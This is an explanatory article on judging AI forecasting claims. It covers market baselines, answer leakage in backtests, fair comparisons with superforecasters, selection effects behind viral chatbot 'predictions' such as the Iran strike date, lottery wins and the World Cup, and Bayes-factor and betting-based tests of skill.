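*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that also builds forecasting systems, measures how much forecasts add to the market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds. It predicts outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a forecast together, and records how much the log score improves. The average improvement was about 0.001 for standard model runs and 0.09 for superforecasters. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts therefore raised the probability given to actual outcomes by about 9%, but this result comes from a single round with 56 market questions. Systems with their own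 research tools did somewhat better than the standard runs, so the preprint doesn't show that Cassi's system adds nothing.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanation for one forecast described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year, so the test is better evidence of the system's sources than of its relative skill.

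### When the answer leaks

A model can also score well because it had access to the outcome. This is a serious risk in backtesting (testing a system on past questions), but it can't happen if every forecast is recorded before the event, as on ForecastBench.

Training data is one source of leakage, because it may include material from after the developer's stated cutoff date, which is only a guide for users. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. Its first response showed no knowledge of the meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They couldn't rule out a good guess, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit.

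Search engines leak information about later events in less obvious ways. A page may keep its original date after an update, or show recent headlines beside an old article. Even a correctly dated page can be a clue if the engine ranks it highly because of later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although the date became famous only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

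The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses only resolved questions and includes "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A model that knows it is taking a backtest can work this out without forecasting.

The AIA Forecaster's developers estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. They had a language model flag suspicious results, then checked 502 cases by hand.

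| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

Leaks appeared in 2.1% of unflagged cases and 20% of flagged ones. The 1.65% estimate is lower than both rates, so it can't be a simple weighted average of them and is best treated as rough.

Leaks in a small share of search results can affect a much larger share of forecasts. If a run reads 20 results and each independently has a 1.65% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 28%. Many leaks will be irrelevant or will cluster on a few questions, so their effect on the score matters more than the share of forecasts they reach. Removing all the flagged responses changed the AIA system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166.

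These checks suggest that leakage had little effect, but they can't catch leaks that the flagging model missed. The finished system scored 0.1076 on the questions where the superforecasters scored 0.1110. If a leak turned an average score of about 0.11 into a perfect one, leaks on about 3% of questions would account for the difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, describes this as the most careful of the backtested parity claims but doesn't accept it as conclusive.

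The AIA developers also ran a live test, which ruled out leakage. On 64 markets that closed within days, their system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. The sample was too small to show which was more accurate, and no superforecasters took part.

### A like-for-like comparison

A fair test gives models and humans the same questions at the same time, with access to the same information. It also compares a crowd with a crowd or an individual with an individual. None of the main comparisons fully meets all these conditions.

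| Comparison | Same questions? | Same moment? | Who competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | No | No, about two years apart | About eight people per question against systems that combine several forecasts |
| AIA Forecaster on the 2024 questions | Yes | No, the system ran later | About eight people per question against ten runs |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Yes | Same season | Ten people against ten bots |
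| Metaculus Cup | Entrants choose which to answer | Same season | Individual people and bots |

Even a short delay between forecasts can affect the comparison. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, the market price from the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767, and the price from ten days earlier had 0.0843. That difference of 0.0076 is larger than Cassi's measured lead over the superforecasters on market questions. Models and humans should therefore forecast within the same few hours or be free to update until the same deadline.

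The Metaculus Cup shows why entrants should also answer the same share of the questions. In spring 2026, a Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those, behind most of them. More specialized bots have done much better. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in late August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best humans.

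Crowd and individual comparisons can give different results, so both are worth reporting. Wilson reports that in FutureEval's summer season, the teams of ten Pros and ten bots scored almost the same, but four Pros individually ranked above every bot. For ForecastBench, reporting both would mean publishing the typical score of one superforecaster beside that of one run, and the score of eight people beside that of eight runs.

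Models and humans have equal information if both or neither can see the market price, both can search the web, and neither can copy the other's forecasts. Good Judgment has proposed a new contest that would let forecasters update their forecasts, use several question formats, and show everyone's forecasts on an open dashboard. The dashboard would have to hide each forecast until the deadline, or a bot could match the superforecasters by copying their answers.

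## Why do some AI predictions look prescient?

Far more people hear about AI forecasting through stories about a chatbot that correctly predicted an event than read the results of forecasting tournaments. These stories rarely mention how many other answers, users and questions could have produced a similar success.

### Four chatbots and one date

On 25 February 2026, The Jerusalem Post published an experiment on how chatbots respond to pressure. The US was building up its forces near Iran, and President Trump had said the previous week that Iran had about 10 to 15 days to make a deal. Negotiators were due to meet in Geneva on the 26th. The newspaper asked four chatbots to "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran" and then pushed each one to narrow its answer.

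| Chatbot | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to name a date | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A list of diplomatic triggers | Evening of 4 March to evening of 6 March |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February |

Claude first replied that any specific date would be made up. It then gave a 40–45% chance of a limited strike followed by a pause, and named a weekend only after another prompt. xAI's Grok named the same Saturday in two different modes, and both times tied the date to the outcome of the Geneva talks. The newspaper observed that the answers became more specific when the models were pressed, although events had become no clearer. Similarly, when asked about the Kesterby bridge, a model gave February a 30% chance, then named a single day when pressed.

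The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Within minutes, people were posting that Grok had predicted the date, according to a follow-up article in The Jerusalem Post. Musk wrote that Grok had "predicted the future accurately" (Republic World, *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?*, 2026).

The newspaper concluded, "It guessed, and the guess matched," and cited an Israeli defense official who told Reuters that planners had set the launch date weeks in advance. If so, Grok may have predicted the right day for the wrong reason, although the launch could still have depended on the talks failing.

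### The chance that somebody is right

Suppose an attack was certain to come in the two weeks after the article appeared, and each of the 14 days was equally likely. A single guess then had a 1 in 14 chance of being right. If the four chatbots guessed independently, the chance that all four were wrong was (13/14)<sup>4</sup>, or 74%, so the chance that at least one was right was 26%.

The chatbots had more than four chances to be right, because most of them named several days. Their answers in the table cover 28 February and every day from 1 to 8 March except the 2nd. That is eight of the 14 days, so there was a 57% chance that at least one chatbot had named the right day. An attack on 2 March would also have fallen within ChatGPT's "danger window", which ran until the 6th.

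If the chance of an attack in those two weeks was 50% rather than 100%, these figures would fall to 13% and 29%. Even then, neither result would have been extraordinary.

Grok's own chance of being right was only 1 in 14, so its success would be mildly impressive if somebody had singled out Grok beforehand, but nobody had a reason to. If the attack had come on 5 March, the story would have been about Gemini. Grok gave the date twice, but that counts as one success because there was only one attack, and a model can repeat an answer without having better evidence for it.

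The same reasoning works for any number of guesses. If *N* independent guesses each have a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

and the expected number of correct guesses is *Np*. The chance of at least one passes 50% when *N* is about 0.69/*p*, or ten guesses in the Iran example.

| Chance that each guess is right | 4 guesses | 1,000 guesses | 1,000,000 guesses |
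|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14 | 26% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.1% | 63% |

Nobody knows the real *N* for the Iran question. The newspaper introduced its test by noting that people kept asking about the date in newsrooms, on social media and in private, so many other users had probably asked the four chatbots the same question.

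### Two lottery winners

Nobody can forecast a fair lottery, so a chatbot can supply winning numbers only by luck. In September 2025, two American women won Powerball prizes, two days apart, with numbers from ChatGPT.

Tammy Carvey of Michigan won $100,000 in the Powerball drawing on 6 September, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Wayne County woman asks ChatGPT to pick her lottery numbers, wins $100K* (2025). Carrie Edwards of Virginia won $150,000 in the drawing on 8 September. She recalls in Northern Virginia Magazine's *Virginia Resident Donates Her $150K Lottery Winnings* (2025) that when she asked ChatGPT for help, it replied that "luck is luck" and gave her five sets of numbers. Both women matched four of the five white balls and the red Powerball. That normally wins $50,000, but both had paid for an option that multiplies smaller prizes, which doubled Carvey's and tripled Edwards's.

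A Powerball player picks five different numbers from 1 to 69 and one from 1 to 26, as NBC Chicago explains. There are 11,238,513 ways to pick the five and 26 ways to pick the one, which makes 292,201,338 possible tickets. To match exactly four white balls, a ticket needs four of the five winning numbers, which can happen in five ways, and one of the 64 losing numbers. The red number must be correct. So 5 × 64 = 320 of the possible tickets win this prize, and the odds are

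292,201,338 / 320 = 913,129 to one ticket

or 1 in 913,129, which agrees with the odds in the Oklahoma Lottery's *WHAT IS DOUBLE PLAY?*.

A million tickets with numbers from ChatGPT should produce about 1.1 winners of this kind on average, with a 67% chance of at least one. Carvey's drawing had a jackpot of almost $1.8 billion, and The Independent's *Woman in ‘disbelief’ after using ChatGPT to pick winning Powerball numbers* reports that she told the Michigan Lottery she plays only when the jackpot "gets up there". Many other people evidently played too. FOX 35 Orlando's *Powerball winner* reports that 232 tickets won $50,000 and 90 won $100,000, so 322 tickets had the same match as hers. If just one in every 322 tickets sold had numbers from a chatbot, we would expect about one of those 322 winning tickets to have them too. Two tickets in the same drawing won the jackpot, though the odds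 for each were 1 in 292 million.

Edwards also had more than one chance. She meant to enter one drawing but accidentally clicked the option for two. If she entered all five sets of numbers in both, she had ten chances, and her odds of a match like this were about 1 in 91,000.

Language models asked for random numbers pick some far more often than others, but this doesn't change a player's chance of a match, because a fair drawing gives every combination the same probability. Futurism's *Woman Asks ChatGPT for Powerball Numbers, Wins $150,000* describes the winner, Edwards, as someone who used the chatbot as a random number generator and got lucky. It also mentions a man in Thailand who said in 2023 that ChatGPT had helped him win a $59 lottery prize.

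### The law of truly large numbers

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller named this effect the law of truly large numbers in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989). They wrote that "with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen."

Diaconis and Mosteller give the example of a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. Newspapers put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is roughly the chance that a particular person wins two particular drawings with one ticket for each. But millions of people buy lottery tickets, many of them every week. Diaconis and Mosteller cite a calculation by Stephen Samuels and George McCabe that the chance of someone in the United States winning twice within seven years was better than even.

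Chatbots make so many predictions that some are likely to come true by chance. If 10,000 people each ask about 20 events and try each question five times, they get a million guesses. If each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, about 1,000 of them will be. A user who gets one right answer in five tries can also forget the four that failed, or never think of them as predictions.

The variety of events matters as much as the number of users. People ask about elections, court rulings, storms and share prices, and nobody decides in advance which correct answer would be remarkable. If each of 200 prominent events in a year has an independent 1% chance of producing an uncanny prediction, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 87%. Someone who later considers only the event that was predicted will calculate a chance of 1%.

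### What counts as a match?

A prediction has many details, and people can decide afterward which ones matter. The viral posts credited Grok with getting the date right, though it had predicted a "limited" US strike. US forces used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to testimony by a Pentagon official quoted in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Israel also took part, and the war was nearly two months old when PolitiFact compiled a timeline of it in late April. If Grok had instead predicted that the US and Israel would launch a long war on 3 March, the same people could have overlooked the wrong date and praised it for foreseeing the scale.

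Accepting near misses quickly raises the chance of a match. If a guess that is wrong by one day also counts, each of the four guesses covers about three of the 14 days, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 26% to about 62%. Diaconis and Mosteller show the same effect with birthdays. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50%. If birthdays one day apart also count, 14 people are enough.

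Time zones can add a second day to a prediction without anybody noticing. ChatGPT's second answer was 3 March in US time, or possibly 4 March in Israel. Conditions can also excuse a wrong date. Grok's date depended on the failure of the Geneva talks, so if nothing had happened on 28 February, its supporters could have argued that the talks had gone well enough.

### Why people mostly see the hits

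An old story about a dishonest stockbroker shows how someone can build a perfect record without any forecasting skill. The broker writes to 6,400 people about a share. He tells half of them that it will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 3,200 who received the correct tip, and again splits them in half. After six weeks of this, 100 people have received six correct tips in a row, and he offers to sell them a seventh.

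Each of those 100 people knows that the chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is only 1 in 64. They don't know about the other 6,300 recipients, so the record looks like skill. Chatbots can create the same impression without anyone planning to deceive, because different users receive different answers and those who happened to receive a correct one have a reason to post it.

Suppose 10,000 people ask chatbots for the date of an attack, and each answer has a 1 in 14 chance of being right. About 714 people will get the correct date and 9,286 a wrong one. If 20% of the first group post their answer but only 0.1% of the second group do, there will be about 143 posts with a correct date and nine with a wrong one. About 94% of the posted answers would then be right, compared with only 7% of all the answers the chatbots gave.

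News coverage can filter predictions in a similar way. The Jerusalem Post had published the incorrect predictions along with the correct one, so anyone can check them. But Al Bawaba's *Which AI app was able to predict exact date of Israel-US attack* (2026), published on the day of the attack, reports Grok's success and says the chatbots otherwise focused on 5 to 15 March. ChatGPT had named 1 and 3 March, so the contrast with Grok was smaller than the article suggested.

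Before the attack, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents covered the same experiment in an AI-generated entry, *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*. The entry classes the test as a hazard because such answers could spread misinformation. It names neither Grok nor 28 February, because no date stood out from the others yet.

How widely a correct prediction spreads also depends on which model made it. Musk owns X, the social network where people could use Grok and where many were already sharing news of the war. The Jerusalem Post thinks this helps explain why the claim spread so fast. A correct date from Claude or Gemini would not have had that advantage, and neither model has an owner with such a large audience and a commercial interest in the story.

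### Spain, the favorite

The next big success attributed to Grok came in July 2026, when Spain won the men's soccer World Cup. *Grok Илона Маска точно назвал победителя чемпионата мира по футболу* (Jin, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that an X user pointed out that Grok had picked Spain in April. Musk responded that Grok was excellent at forecasting.

According to Jin, Grok had looked at bookmakers' odds, prediction markets and computer ratings, and concluded that Spain had the best chance. That is a sensible way to choose a winner, but anyone who read the same odds could have made the same choice. *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?* (Paul, 2026) reports that four chatbots that named Spain in June gave it only about a 16–17% chance. If that was right, the pick was about as likely to succeed as a bet on one number on a die. A correct pick of the United States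 would have been much more surprising, because *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning* (Zeileis, 2026) put the team's chance at 1 in 100.

AFP's *AI replaces Paul the Octopus for 2026 World Cup tips* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude chose Spain, as Grok did. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, chose France, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen chose Argentina. Fabunmi's *World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that Gemini also favored Spain.

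The same chatbots picked different favorites in other tests. Sify summarizes one by the financial news site MarketWatch, and *DeepSeek、Kimi、千问等AI押注世界杯* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), reports on another.

| Chatbot | Reported by AFP or Fabunmi | Reported in another test |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Spain | Argentina (MarketWatch) |
| Claude | Spain | France (MarketWatch) |
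| Gemini | Spain | Netherlands (MarketWatch) |
| Qwen | Argentina | Spain (National Business Daily) |
| DeepSeek | Argentina | France (National Business Daily) |

The tests probably differed in their dates, prompts and model versions, so chance variation between runs can't explain all the disagreement. But after the final, supporters of any of the first four chatbots could point to a time it had named the champion. If France had won, supporters of Claude and DeepSeek could have done the same.

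Kimi, another Chinese model, had even more chances to be right. Its developer's announcement of a plan to forecast every match with 300 cooperating agents listed Spain and France among the most likely champions and suggested that people were underrating Germany. Kimi named Argentina when a reporter for National Business Daily asked who would win. The developer did warn that its forecasts were very likely to be wrong.

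Between them, the chatbots had picked Spain, France, Argentina and the Netherlands, and had highlighted Germany. If Spain had a 16% chance of winning and the other four averaged 8% each, there was a 48% chance that at least one chatbot had named the champion, even without counting the answers users got at home.

### When everyone asks the same few models

The formula for many guesses assumes that the guesses are independent, as random lottery tickets nearly are. Chatbot users' predictions are not close to independent, because most users ask the same few models. Two people who ask the same model about Iran are likely to get similar answers, and two different models may base their answers on the same news.

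Suppose 1,000 people ask for the date of the attack, each date again has a 1 in 14 chance, and the answers can be arranged in three ways:

| Who receives which date | Chance that anybody is right | Number right when anybody is | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives an independent guess | almost 100% | about 71 | 71 |
| Five models each give one date to 200 users, and all five dates differ | 36% | 200 | 71 |
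| One model gives everyone the same date | 7% | 1,000 | 71 |

When answers cluster, the expected number of correct ones stays the same, but they come in bursts or not at all, so it is less likely that anybody will be right about a particular event. An estimate that uses the number of users as *N* can therefore overstate the probability of a hit by chance. The number of different answers in circulation is a better choice for *N*.

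If a model gives all 1,000 of its users the same date for each of 100 unrelated events, and each date has a 1 in 14 chance of being right, it will be right about seven times. Each time, 1,000 people can show that a chatbot told them the date in advance. Their posts all come from one guess, even though they look like 1,000 independent confirmations. The other roughly 93 events each produce 1,000 wrong answers, which few people will bother to share.

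Agreement between different models can be misleading for the same reason. In the National Business Daily test, five of seven Chinese models named Spain and gave strikingly similar reasons. One of the main ones was that respected forecasting models and institutions already favored Spain. The four chatbots in Paul's article also agreed. Four independent guesses, each with a one in six chance, would all be right only about once in 1,300 tries, while four chatbots repeating the bookmakers' favorite would all be right about once in six.

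In March 2005, long before chatbots, 110 Powerball tickets won second prize in a single drawing, when officials expected about four. Jennifer 8. Lee reported in the *New York Times* that the winners had taken their numbers from fortune cookies, and that a factory in Queens had printed the same numbers on the fortunes. A chatbot that gives many players the same numbers could produce a similar cluster of winners. It wouldn't improve anyone's odds, and the winners would have to share any jackpot.

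## How can a striking prediction be tested for skill?

Grok named 28 February as the day of the attack on Iran, and The Jerusalem Post published that answer three days beforehand. How far this should raise anyone's opinion of Grok depends on how much likelier the success was if Grok had skill than if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of skill after seeing some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by

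P(evidence | skill) / P(evidence | no skill)

This ratio is called the Bayes factor. Suppose an informed model would name the right day 40% of the time and an uninformed one 1 time in 14. The factor for a hit is then 0.4 ÷ (1/14), or 5.6. Someone who had given Grok a 10% chance of being informed (odds of 1 to 9) should raise that to about 38% (odds of 5.6 to 9) after a hit. A miss would have had a factor of 0.6 ÷ (13/14), or 0.65, and lowered the 10% to about 7%.

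The 40% figure is generous. If the best possible forecast from public information would have been right about the day only 10% of the time, the factor for a hit is only 1.4.

### Where selection enters

The 5.6 applies if somebody chose the model and the question before the outcome. Most people heard about Grok from a post that appeared because the date was right, and they would have seen a similar post if another chatbot had been right instead. Their evidence is only that at least one of *N* answers was correct, so both probabilities in the ratio change:

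Bayes factor = (1 − 0.6<sup>*N*</sup>) / (1 − (13/14)<sup>*N*</sup>)

This compares a world where every chatbot is informed with one where none is, and treats the *N* answers as independent.

| Answers that could have become the story | Bayes factor for "somebody got it right" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.03 |

If 50 answers have been shared, at least one is almost certain to be right even if chatbots have no skill, so hearing that one was right is almost no evidence of skill.

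Someone who knows about the misses can improve on this formula. Counting the newspaper's four chatbots as one hit and three misses gives a factor of 5.6 × 0.65³, or about 1.5, in favor of chatbots in general being informed. For Grok alone the factor is still 5.6, provided the other chatbots' misses are not evidence about Grok. That factor must be applied to the odds a person would have given on 25 February that Grok was informed, when there was no reason to prefer it to the other three. Raising those odds because of the hit and then multiplying by 5.6 would count the hit twice.

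### Finding the original and counting the rest

Checking a famous prediction starts with finding a dated copy, preferably one that the person making the claim can't edit. The OECD entry on the newspaper's experiment, also dated 25 February, is independent evidence that the test took place before the attack, but it doesn't show what Grok answered. A screenshot posted after the event would be much weaker evidence than either, since anyone can alter or crop it.

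The full conversation matters as well as the date because it shows whether the user suggested the model's answer, how often they pressed for a more exact one, and any uncertainty stated in the answers. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grok's answer in a later check repeated its date but also noted uncertainty and listed factors that could push the attack into early March. A complete record can prove that the prediction came before the event, but it can't rule out a lucky guess.

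The next step is to count the other predictions: the same user's other attempts, the answers other models gave, and the other questions people asked at the time. Published tests are easy to count, but only the companies that run the chatbots could search private chats. An outsider's count is therefore a minimum, and a Bayes factor calculated from it will usually be too high.

### Rerunning the model

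An evaluator can then give the same prompts, including every follow-up, to the same version of the model 100 times. If 28 February comes up in six runs, the model gave the published answer largely by chance. If it comes up in 90, the model gives that answer consistently, but it is still only one prediction about one event.

It can be difficult to get the same version of a model. Paleka and colleagues note that the vast majority of developers don't change a version's weights (the numbers it learned in training) after release, and anyone can keep a copy of an open model. But companies withdraw old versions of closed models, and they can change a chat app's search tools and hidden instructions without changing the model. Once the old version is gone, an evaluator can test only its successor, which may behave differently.

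A rerun can also expose the model to the outcome. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff, because weights fixed before the attack can't contain news of it. Hidden instructions can still give the model later news. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions in Anthropic's Claude app included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

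Web search is the biggest risk, because a search about Iran now returns pages about the war. Turning search off removes the leak, but it also removes the February news that the model may have used. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping an index of web pages from each period and searching it with a simple keyword method that was not trained on later events. Filtering a live search is less reliable. If a page originally predicted peace and its publisher later updated it, the filter deletes the whole page, including evidence that might have misled the model.

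Leaks mostly push a model toward the right answer, so a rerun in which few answers name 28 February is more trustworthy than one in which nearly all do.

### Comparing the forecast with that day's price

In further runs, the evaluator should ask for a probability for each day and for no attack at all. The evaluator also needs a better baseline, because giving each of 14 days an equal chance ignores what people knew at the time. The prediction market Polymarket had a separate market for each day in February. Its rules, reproduced on Accrue's *US next strikes Iran on...?*, specified US Eastern time, counted air, drone and missile strikes, and excluded cyberattacks.

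On 23 February, the market put the chance of a US strike on Iran by the 27th at 13%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026). The tracking site Persian Popoff's *US Strikes Iran By...?* (2026) recorded that by the 25th, the chance of a strike by the 28th was only 10%, and the chance of one by 15 March was 47%. The price fell from 13% to 10% even though the deadline was a day later, so the evaluator needs the price from the moment the model answered.

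If the 10% was spread evenly over the last four days of February, each day had about a 2.5% chance. The other 37 points covered the first 15 days of March, also about 2.5% a day. Traders apparently didn't favor the 28th over other days, so Grok can't simply have copied the date from them.

Comparing Grok's forecast with the market's would test its skill on only one event. If Grok's runs averaged 20% for an attack by 28 February, it gave the outcome twice the market's probability. Its log score would then be better by ln 2, or 0.69, a Bayes factor of 2 for its forecast over the market's. If the runs averaged only 5%, Grok did worse than the market even though it named the right day.

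### New questions, written down first

The only way to avoid the selection problem is to test the model on questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The evaluator preregisters the test by publishing the exact model version, the prompt, the number of runs and how they will be combined, the questions and their resolution rules, the baseline, the scoring method and the end date. The original successful prediction doesn't count toward the result, because it is the reason for running the test.

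One test is to ask the model ten unrelated questions, each with 14 equally likely dates. Suppose an informed model would pick the right date 40% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. Each hit then multiplies the odds of skill by 5.6, and each miss multiplies them by 0.65. Four hits and six misses give odds of about 72 to 1 in favor of the informed model, while one hit and nine misses give about 9 to 1 against it. Ten questions are enough here because 40% is so far from 7%, but separating two good forecasters can take thousands.

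Registration alone doesn't stop a developer from registering 50 versions of a model privately and announcing only the one that did best, so the full list of registered tests has to be public. The result also applies only to the version tested and to similar questions. Alexander writes, for example, that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that both have kept underestimating progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

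### From $35 to $2 million

A bet on a prediction market resembles a forecast registered in advance because it is dated, the market price provides a baseline, and the bettor loses money if the bet is wrong. Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as the ideal final test of a forecasting system, with results reported by topic and by how far ahead the forecasts were made.

In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a startup founder had told him his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The startup is Preseen, and Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, names the founder as Theo Summer and puts the total at roughly $1.9 million. Agarwal's firm led Preseen's first investment round, so it has a financial interest in the story.

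How likely is such growth by luck? A fair bet costs exactly what it is worth on average. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and costs 25 cents when the event has a 25% chance, gains 75 cents a quarter of the time and loses 25 cents otherwise, which averages zero. No way of choosing or sizing such bets can change the average result, so a bettor who starts with $35 and adds nothing will have $35 on average at the end. Let *p* be the chance of reaching $2 million, and say the bettor stops there. Since the account can't go below zero, the average is at least *p* × $2,000,000. Therefore

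*p* ≤ 35 / 2,000,000 = 1 / 57,143

In 1939 Jean Ville published the general result that a bettor without an edge has at most a 1 in *c* chance of ever multiplying their money by *c*, however long they play. Fees only make success less likely. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) retells Ville's result as the story of a gambler who keeps betting until he wins the casino's entire capital.

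A bettor who takes large risks can get close to this limit. Staking everything on each of 16 fair bets at even odds turns $35 into $2.29 million with a probability of 1 in 65,536. But someone who starts with $35 and makes 1,000 such bets, staking 5% of their money each time, has less than a one in a trillion chance of reaching $2 million. The list of bets is therefore as important as the final balance when judging skill.

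Ville's result also gives a simple test. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) points out that 20-fold growth in the bettor's money, whenever it occurs, is enough to reject luck at the usual 5% level. An evaluator can therefore check the balance every day without invalidating the test. The evaluator can also multiply growth from separate tests, as *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains for research groups with independent data, so tripling the money in one season and growing it sevenfold in the next counts as 21-fold growth.

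This growth is closely related to the Bayes factor. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) treats the factor by which a bet multiplies the bettor's money as a ratio of two probabilities for the outcome. If a contract on an event costs 50 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance could put 70% of their money on yes and 30% on no. If the event happens, their money is multiplied by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, which is also the Bayes factor for their forecast over the market's.

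### How many bettors could have told this story?

If somebody had picked out Summer before his first bet, 1 in 57,143 would be very strong evidence of an edge. But the story became known because he won. If *N* people without an edge each tried to turn $35 into $2 million, the chance that at least one succeeded could be as high as *N*/57,143. His record would still pass the 5% test if he was the best of about 2,900 such people, but not if he was the best of 30,000.

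The number of accounts on Polymarket, Kalshi's rival, suggests how large the pool might be. Gomez-Cram describes a study of 1.7 million accounts there in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* If all of them had tried the all-or-nothing route, up to 30 would have reached $2 million by luck.

In practice, few people bet that way. Among 11,989 Polymarket accounts that Pew Research Center (2026) followed for six weeks, 58% gained or lost less than $100, and 24% made fewer than ten trades. If one account in 100 took such risks, there would be 17,000 candidates and at most a 30% chance of a lucky winner among them. The story's Bayes factor might then be only 3 or 4, instead of thousands, even if a skilled winner were certain to turn up in a world where AI bettors have an edge.

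On Polymarket, profit is a poor guide to skill. Gomez-Cram and his coauthors compared each account's trades with random ones and found that about 3% of accounts made profits that luck couldn't explain. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed skill, and about 60% of the lucky winners later lost money, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*. But the comparison did detect real skill. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of the skilled traders still qualified as skilled on data not used to identify them.

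The Currency's *why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets* describes John Pederson, a former line cook who turned about $2,000 into $41,000 on Kalshi, partly with a sports strategy developed with AI. His money grew 20.5-fold, just enough to pass the 5% test. He then bet all of it that a celebrity would say a particular word on television, and lost.

An evaluator also needs the complete account history. If a bettor started with $35 but later deposited another $2,000, the bound becomes about 1 in 980. Any losing accounts the bettor held under other names would weaken it further.

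Even a real edge may not come from forecasting. IBTimes UK's *Suspected Insiders Reportedly Made Nearly £780K Betting on a US Strike* reports that six suspected insiders bet on the US strike on Iran, and that the largest account bought 560,680 shares at about 10.8 cents each and made $494,375. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) describes a more ordinary source of profit: professionals offer bets to casual users, who lose a disproportionate amount on very unlikely events. Nothing in the reports about Summer suggests inside information, but an account balance alone can't show whether an AI made good forecasts or a person found badly priced bets.

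### The case for skill

A modest edge could turn $35 into $2 million in seven months. A bettor who wins 55% of bets at even odds and stakes 10% of the account each time would typically need about 2,200 bets, or about ten a day. An automated system could place that many if it found enough bets and enough people to take the other side. Without an edge, the same growth would require a far more improbable run of wins, especially if the stakes were small.

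Preseen's results in tournaments scored by others are also hard to dismiss. According to Agarwal, its bot finished first of 164 in the fall 2025 FutureEval tournament. That win could have been singled out because it was a success, but anyone could then have chosen the bot for testing before the next contests began. It went on to come third in the spring Metaculus Cup and win Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on finance, against human competitors.

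The Cup result is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. If the 54 entrants who forecast most of the questions were equally good, each would have had a 1 in 18 chance of finishing in the top three. Astral Codex Ten notes that the bot was only around 40th partway through the summer Cup. Still, the bot succeeded in separate contests, and luck would have to explain all of those successes as well as the money.

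Alexander believes the founder, partly because forecasters had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027. The odds of skill were therefore already fairly high before he heard about the $2 million, so even a modest Bayes factor leaves skill the more likely explanation.

The founder says the winning run can't be repeated. That could be true even if the run came from skill, since an edge can disappear when other traders adapt or when the bets become too large for the market. A new test wouldn't need another $2 million. If Preseen announced a single new account with $35 and published every bet, reaching $700 would pass the 5% test.
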